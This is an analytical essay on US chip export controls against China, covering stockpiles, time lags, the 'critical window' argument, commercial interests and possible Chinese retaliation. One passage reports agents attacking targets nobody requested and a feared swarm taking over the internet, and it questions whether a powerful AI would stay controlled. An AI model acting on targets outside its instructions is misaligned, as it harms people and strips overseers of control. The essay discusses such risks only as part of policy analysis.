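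Leading developers eventually stop using old chips for their largest training runs. Epoch AI looked at five recent chip designs no longer used for such runs and found that the median time from a chip's release to the last leading model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Developers can still use the chips after that to serve users and run smaller experiments.

Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Amazon has cut its figure from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet use six, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李, 2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks such lives are too long and overstate the companies' profits. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper,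 2026) does not find them unreasonable. Either way, a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

### What a complete ban does

Suppose two rivals each have 1 million H100e. A ban completely cuts off the first, which makes no chips of its own, while the second triples its stock each year, as the world did in 2025. If no chips wear out, the second has 3 million after one year and 9 million after two, while the first still has 1 million. The ninefold gap comes entirely from the second rival's growth.

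If each year the leader's stock grows by a factor of g and the follower loses a fraction d of its chips, the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's grows by a factor of g ÷ (1 − d) a year. In the table, both start with equal stocks.

| Leader's yearly growth | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 2 years | After 2 years, if the follower also loses 10% of its chips a year | Time to a tenfold ratio, with no losses |
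|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 11.1 | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 12.6 years |

How long a ban takes to have a large effect depends mainly on how fast the other side grows. Breakage becomes important only when that growth is slow, and then many chips could fail at about the same time. A country that tripled its stock every year until the ban bought two thirds of its chips in the final year. If every chip lasted exactly six years, the country would lose a third of its stock over the first five years and the rest in the sixth.

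A follower whose stock of chips is frozen can close a ninefold gap in computing power only through better algorithms. That would take two years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or about nine months if it rose 20-fold each year.

China still has a supply of new chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026, 880,000 H100 equivalents, would by itself increase the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside the country by about half. If the American stock tripled over the same year, the ratio of American to Chinese stock would roughly double.

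### From rule to released model

New chips take months to affect the models that people can use. Installation takes three to six months. Training then takes about two months for a model like DeepSeek's V3 and up to five and a half for one like GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. If that gap is one to three months, the total delay is about 6 to 15 months.

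Export controls take longer to have an effect if chips have to wait for a building and a power connection. This wait also slows the leader, whose new chips widen the gap only once they are running. Chips in transit or in storage give the follower some extra time. If Corvino is right that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, Chinese companies could keep switching on more chips long after imports stopped.

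The gap must also grow enough for tests to detect it. The measured lag for a single model can be off by nearly three months. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the compute ratio has to rise by a factor of almost 1.9 to lengthen the lag by that much. With the ratio doubling every year, this takes about 11 months. The effect of cutting off a supply of chips should therefore become visible about 17 to 26 months after the cutoff.

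| Control | Supply that it ended | When the effect should become visible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, chips | A100 and H100 | Hardly at all, because the H800 was as fast at arithmetic |
| October 2023, chips | H800 | March to December 2025 |
| December 2024, memory | Foreign HBM, once the stockpile runs out at the end of 2026 | Mid-2028 to early 2029 |
| April 2025, chips | H20 | September 2026 to June 2027 |

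These dates are rough and probably early, because smuggling, renting and the H20 kept the ratio from growing as fast as the calculation assumes. The limits on chip-making tools take even longer to have an effect. A Chinese fab begun in October 2022 would have reached full output between early 2026 and early 2027, so the lack of tools is only now reducing the number of chips China makes.

The rule on renting chips abroad is different because it can take working chips away from their users. Starting in mid-2027, models that would have used those chips could be missing. This would add about two months to the American lead, which is less than the error in measuring that lead.

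Early verdicts on the 2022 rules were premature, including the one *Rethinking LLM Advancement* based on DeepSeek's V3. V3 was trained on H800s, which were still legal to sell to China for a year after the first rules. It therefore showed that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but it didn't show how well a country can do without new chips.

By this timetable, the effect of losing the H800 should have been visible by the end of 2025. Yet the lags measured in 2026, mostly six to nine months, are not clearly longer than the earlier average of seven. Defenders of the controls can no longer explain this by the delay alone, though smuggling, rented chips and copying could account for it.

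A fixed speed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, they become about seven times as fast in four years, while the fastest chip a seller can export without a licence stays the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent loosening of the rules cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

### Stockpiles of memory and dies

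Buyers who expect a ban can bring their purchases forward. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the controls on it took effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, so Huawei's share was enough for about a million 910Cs. That is roughly 780,000 H100e, not much less than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

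Based on Epoch AI's production estimates, Huawei had used almost three quarters of this memory by the end of 2025. The rest would be enough for about 280,000 chips and should run out in 2026. The memory is also an older type, and its stacks are too small for the new Ascend 950DT, so Huawei can use it only in an older design.

Huawei illicitly had TSMC make 2.9 million processor dies, on wafers worth about $500 million. A 910C takes two dies and the older 910B takes one. If all the dies in these chips came from TSMC, Huawei had used about 1.9 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in packaging. The million left in reserve would be almost enough for the 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026, so the dies would run out at about the same time as the memory. They would last longer if SMIC made some of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips.

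Advance notice weakens a control because buyers can quickly stockpile what they would normally buy over a much longer period. A company that buys at five times its usual rate during three months' notice gains an extra year's supply. The faster the leader grows, the less time a stockpile makes up for. Doubling the follower's stock offsets less than eight months of the leader's growth if the leader triples its stock each year, but 20 months if the leader's stock grows by only half each year.

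A government can shorten the warning, as BIS did when it put the rental rule into effect three days after announcing it. But companies cannot point out mistakes in a rule they have not seen, and a government that wants its allies to adopt the same limits has to negotiate with them first, which gives buyers time to hear of the plan. Buyers can also acquire chips before they are restricted without any warning, as DeepSeek did with its A100s.

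### Stockpiles of tools and spare parts

Stockpiled chipmaking tools can add more to a country's compute than stockpiled chips, which add to it only once, because the tools help to make new chips every year. A set of tools that can produce 500,000 H100e a year supplies 2.5 million in five years, five times as much as a stockpile of 500,000 H100e in finished chips. Giving buyers notice of a control on tools can therefore weaken export controls for longer than giving them notice of a control on chips, although buyers benefit later, after they have installed the tools and raised their yield.

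A fab with two years' worth of spare parts for its machines can maintain its output for about two years after its suppliers stop deliveries. After that, it may have to strip some machines to repair others, and production falls. A ban on servicing can take effect sooner than a ban on parts, because the fab cannot stockpile the work of the foreign engineers who maintain its most complicated tools.

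Chinese companies may now be stockpiling tools for joining dies. Huawei needs these tools for its stacked chips, and American rules mostly don't restrict them. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls such sales a noisy signal of stockpiling, since an expanding factory would place the same orders.

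## The critical-window argument for export controls

New chip controls take one to two years to affect the AI models people use, and they will lose most of their force if Chinese factories learn to make good chips in volume. Many supporters of the controls accept both points. They expect the years in between to matter most, because AI is approaching a critical window, a limited period in which relative AI capability counts for far more than before or after. The argument has four premises:

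1. A takeoff is likely within a few years.
2. Export controls keep China short of chips during those years.
3. The extra lead they produce is large enough to affect what happens.
4. Most of the costs, above all a stronger Chinese chip industry, arrive after the window has closed.

Someone who accepts all four can agree with critics that the controls will fail in the long run and still want them now.

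### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the argument's most persistent advocate. He co-wrote The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (January 2025), which called for strong export controls and expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Later that month, amid the alarm over DeepSeek, he wrote an essay calling limits on China's access to chips "existentially important", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. He expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Even if the United States and China then had equally good AI, he argued, China could put more talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead in everything else.

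The AI Futures Project considers 2027 and 2028 the crucial years. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement of the chip rules is weak, but a large lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong. It thinks moving from weak to strong enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars, and notes that BIS has a budget of only $200 million. The group worries most about losing control of AI, and would prefer an international agreement to a race.

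Anthropic's *2028*, from May 2026, describes two scenarios. In one, American companies release models in 2028 with major new abilities that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. The company expects people to look back on 2026 as the year American AI had its chance to pull far ahead.

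Amodei returned to the subject in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that mainly asks AI companies to slow down. He wrote that tighter measures against China could widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which he called the window when AI matters most geopolitically (People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

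| Statement | Date | Years expected to be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay on DeepSeek | January 2025 | 2026–2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | 2027–2028 |
| Anthropic's *2028* | May 2026 | Up to 2028 |
| Amodei's essay on pacing | September 2026 | Up to 2029–2031 |

In 20 months, the projected end of the window moved from 2027 to between 2029 and 2031. The later dates make the argument harder to defend, because the AI Futures Project expects China to make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak.

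### Commercial interests

Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, so it gains if those models fall behind. It also buys chips, which are in short supply, and every chip that Nvidia may not sell to China is one more for American customers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and has spoken of a $30 trillion market for its products. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company gains value and political influence when people believe its technology will decide national security.

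The policy also has some costs for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic in the Senate, says the company has refused since September 2025 to serve any business with a majority owner based in China, wherever that business operates.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because the controls cost it much of its Chinese market. According to Lawfare, it reports no revenue from direct US government contracts, so it depends little on the government as a customer. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the position of Nvidia and Microsoft. When President Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Amodei called the decision a "major mistake", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Trump later took Nvidia's chief executive,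 Jensen Huang, on a visit to China. Kerpen's *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China* welcomed this and described export controls as sanctions America imposes on itself.

Anthropic points out that most Chinese claims that the export controls are useless come from officials and state media, who have a reason to say so because they want Washington to drop the controls.

### Whether a takeoff is near

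Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard throughout that human-level AI is two years away. In May 2026 he mocked Anthropic for moving the date from 2026 to 2028. Repeated delays are a good reason to doubt a forecast, though Amodei's original one can't be judged wrong until the end of 2027.

The evidence has also changed since Ding wrote. Amodei reported in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model also used experiments more efficiently than human experts. But no model invented anything, and reported productivity gains were still too small for progress to keep accelerating on its own. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that superintelligence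 could arrive in three to five years if scaling laws hold, but that researchers disagree on whether it will. A takeoff in the next few years is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is more likely than not.

Ding's deeper objection is that a powerful model, once built, would still take time to put to use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread through economies. Electricity also changed armies slowly, and far more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons. Ding sees the same slow adjustment in AI companies. Three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work.

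A takeoff could begin without wide adoption, however, because only the few companies that build AI need to use it for research. These companies adopt it quickly, and the research compute OpenAI used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Ding's history is stronger evidence about what happens after a takeoff begins. Factories, hospitals and armies may take many years to adopt what the laboratories produce, and a follower whose models are a year behind could catch up before the leader has made full use of its own.

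### How much of the lead comes from the controls

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the shortage of chips was the most severe problem. He expected tighter American rules to widen the gap in AI adoption "in the short term", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Feith (2026), in Senate testimony that June, attributed a significant part of the growing gap between American and Chinese chips to the controls.

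But China would have less compute even without the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much new compute. If their total compute also reached 6.4 times that of Chinese companies, and Chinese companies' effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the difference in spending would account for nearly seven months of the American lead and the higher price for a little over two. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they need.

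The Institute for Progress's scenarios imply that the controls have a larger effect. If unrestricted sales cut the American advantage in new compute from 10 times to 1.7 times, and the advantage in total compute fell similarly, the lead would shrink by more than eight months. The two estimates differ mainly because the institute assumes that Chinese companies would spend far more on chips if they could buy good ones. DeepSeek's recent fundraising for computing power fits that assumption.

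A contribution of two to nine months is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. To reach that goal, the United States would also have to close the remaining gaps in the rules and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

### What extra months would buy

Anthropic's best example is computer security. Firefox's developers, who had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used those flaws to break into American infrastructure. Ding sees some merit in this argument because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government. But he finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

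The argument fits cybersecurity unusually well because software can find and exploit a flaw without new factories or troops. Other military uses are slower. Amodei fears that a country with better AI could dominate others with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, answers that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide. He wants advocates to name the capability in which a lead would matter and explain why the other side could not counter it.

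Anthropic partly agrees. It ranks the quality of models as the most important of four areas of competition, but says that a country with slightly weaker models could still win by adopting them faster. Ding doubts that China would adopt them faster. He notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and his research finds China well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. If he is right, the United States has less to fear from a China with equally good models, and so less reason to prevent China from getting them.

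The leader must also be able to control what it builds. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national power. If it would not, building that AI first would endanger the leader.

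### Which costs come later

Critics' most common objection is that export controls could lead to a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. Ding warns that controls may speed up that industry's growth and encourage companies to rearrange their supply chains to avoid future controls. He thinks these drawbacks matter more, and the benefits less, if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power. Writing in a law journal, Steinfeld (2025) takes the controls' aims as given and argues that in many ways the controls fail, or risk failing, to meet them.

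Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years earlier. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* added that selling American chips would not divert the Communist Party from this goal. Events since then support the claim. Chinese regulators restricted purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) said that China did not even want the newer chips on offer. Chinese companies were keener than their government and reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers.

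China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the export controls, but the controls can still speed it up. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to tolerate the bugs in Huawei's technology, and now DeepSeek's engineers are helping to fix them. The important question is how many years sooner China will become self-sufficient because of the controls, and nobody has a good estimate.

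The answer probably differs between chips and tools, because a ban on finished chips gives Chinese chip makers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools makes it harder for them to produce chips. The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces the rules strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. On that view, strict controls on tools would delay the growth in Chinese production that critics fear.

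Anthropic also reverses the argument about Huawei's customers. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies meet part of their demand with American chips, which frees Huawei to sell its own chips abroad. This is plausible as long as Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, as in 2026.

Some costs do not wait, however. Nvidia loses Chinese sales at once, and China can retaliate within weeks.

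### The break-even

Let p be the probability of a takeoff inside the window. B is the benefit of the controls if it comes then, and C is their later cost if it does not. The controls are worth having if:

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

| Later cost as a share of the benefit (C ÷ B) | Probability of a takeoff needed to justify the controls |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
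| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |

Someone who thinks an early takeoff would decide the fate of democracy can support the controls even if they think one is quite unlikely. If the probability is 5 percent, the benefit of the controls in an early takeoff has to be at least 19 times the harm they do without one.

The probability depends partly on how long the window stays open. The table assumes that it closes when China can make significant numbers of its own chips, in 2032 under weak enforcement and 2038 under strong enforcement. Those dates are 6 and 12 years from the end of 2026. The table also assumes the same chance of a takeoff in every year until one happens.

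| Yearly chance of a takeoff | Chance by 2032 | Highest C ÷ B that still justifies controls | Chance by 2038 | Highest C ÷ B that still justifies controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 0.36 | 46% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.88 | 72% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 | 93% | 14 |

Even at a 5 percent yearly chance, strong enforcement more than doubles the harm that the controls can justify. Strong enforcement may also increase that harm by provoking retaliation or a more determined Chinese effort. The AI Futures Project grants that if the takeoff does not come until the 2030s, China will be in a strong position in both chips and electricity.

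If new controls take two years to affect released models, they will also come too late to help with a takeoff in 2027 or 2028. If the chance of a takeoff is 10 percent each year, the probability of one between 2029 and 2032 is 28 percent, and the probability of none by 2032 is 53 percent. If a takeoff before 2029 brings neither B nor C, a new control is worthwhile only if C is less than 0.52 times B, down from 0.88. The people who expect a takeoff soonest therefore have the weakest case for new limits on chip sales, though they have a good case for keeping existing limits. The rule on renting chips abroad is an exception, since it can take effect sooner.

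The formula also assumes that the controls always change the outcome of a takeoff and that they cause all of the later cost. Suppose B is 10, C is 4 and p is 40 percent. The expected benefit is 4 and the expected cost is 2.4, so the controls are worthwhile. If they change the outcome in only half of the possible takeoffs, the expected benefit falls to 2, which is less than the cost. But if half of China's progress in chips would have happened without the controls, the expected cost falls to 1.2 and the controls are worthwhile again. Lost sales and retaliation occur whether or not there is a takeoff, so they count in full toward the expected cost. Reasonable estimates can support either answer, and most of the published debate gives no numbers.

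### Slowing down without losing the lead

In his essays on pacing, Amodei argues that AI companies can also use a lead to take the time they need to make their models safe. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk. But Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down more than that, Amodei warns, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid.

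A company that works at half speed loses half a month of lead each month. An eight-month lead would then last 16 months, and the company's progress would be delayed by eight months. The lags measured in 2026 were mostly six to nine months, so the present lead would not cover the year or two that Amodei wants. A lead of 12 to 24 months, the range in Anthropic's paper, would be enough. A smaller lead would also be enough if Chinese developers slowed down too because they had less to copy.

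According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington to widen the lead by blocking sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by acting against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. He also called for action against unauthorised distillation and for better security at AI companies. BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad two months later.

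In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

A slowdown weakens the case for controls by making a takeoff inside the window less likely. A takeoff that would have come in 2029 might come in 2031, about when the AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese chip output if enforcement is weak. But a country that wants to slow down also needs its lead to last longer, which makes controls on chipmaking tools more valuable to it.

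### How China might react

China has already used trade to push back. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to a truce in South Korea. Washington suspended the rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and Beijing paused limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The National Interest argues that fear of such disruption now shapes American chip policy. A control does harm and brings no lasting benefit if it provokes enough retaliation to make Washington back down.

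A conflict over Taiwan is a more dangerous possibility. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. They could see a large American lead as a sign that their own time to act was running out. Export controls also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped, since it cannot freely buy their best chips. China would still lose its smuggled supply and new chips for the data centers it rents abroad, in addition to the far larger losses from a war.

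In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first through covert means and cyberattacks and in the extreme by striking data centers. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a compute lead gives less of an advantage than the number of chips suggests, because the leader can use it only while its data centers keep running, and the largest ones are hard to hide. An attacker would have to risk a wider war, though, and would need to detect a takeoff early enough to stop it.

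The effect of export controls on safety agreements is disputed. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The paper proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to win an agreement that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if the United States would ease the pressure in return, which is hard to combine with widening its lead throughout the window.

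China's response to Amodei's September essay suggests that the two aims do conflict. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Some engineers are distrustful too. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that he kept working because others would build it anyway if he stopped.

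The United States and China have still reached narrow agreements while the controls have been in force. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither this nor the nuclear agreement limits what anyone may build.

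An AI treaty would need a way to check compliance, and Ding warns that tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation on verification. One proposal is to build monitoring features into the chips. But if Chinese developers are running their largest models on Huawei's chips when the treaty takes effect, features in American chips will not show what those developers are doing, and inspectors will need Huawei's cooperation too.
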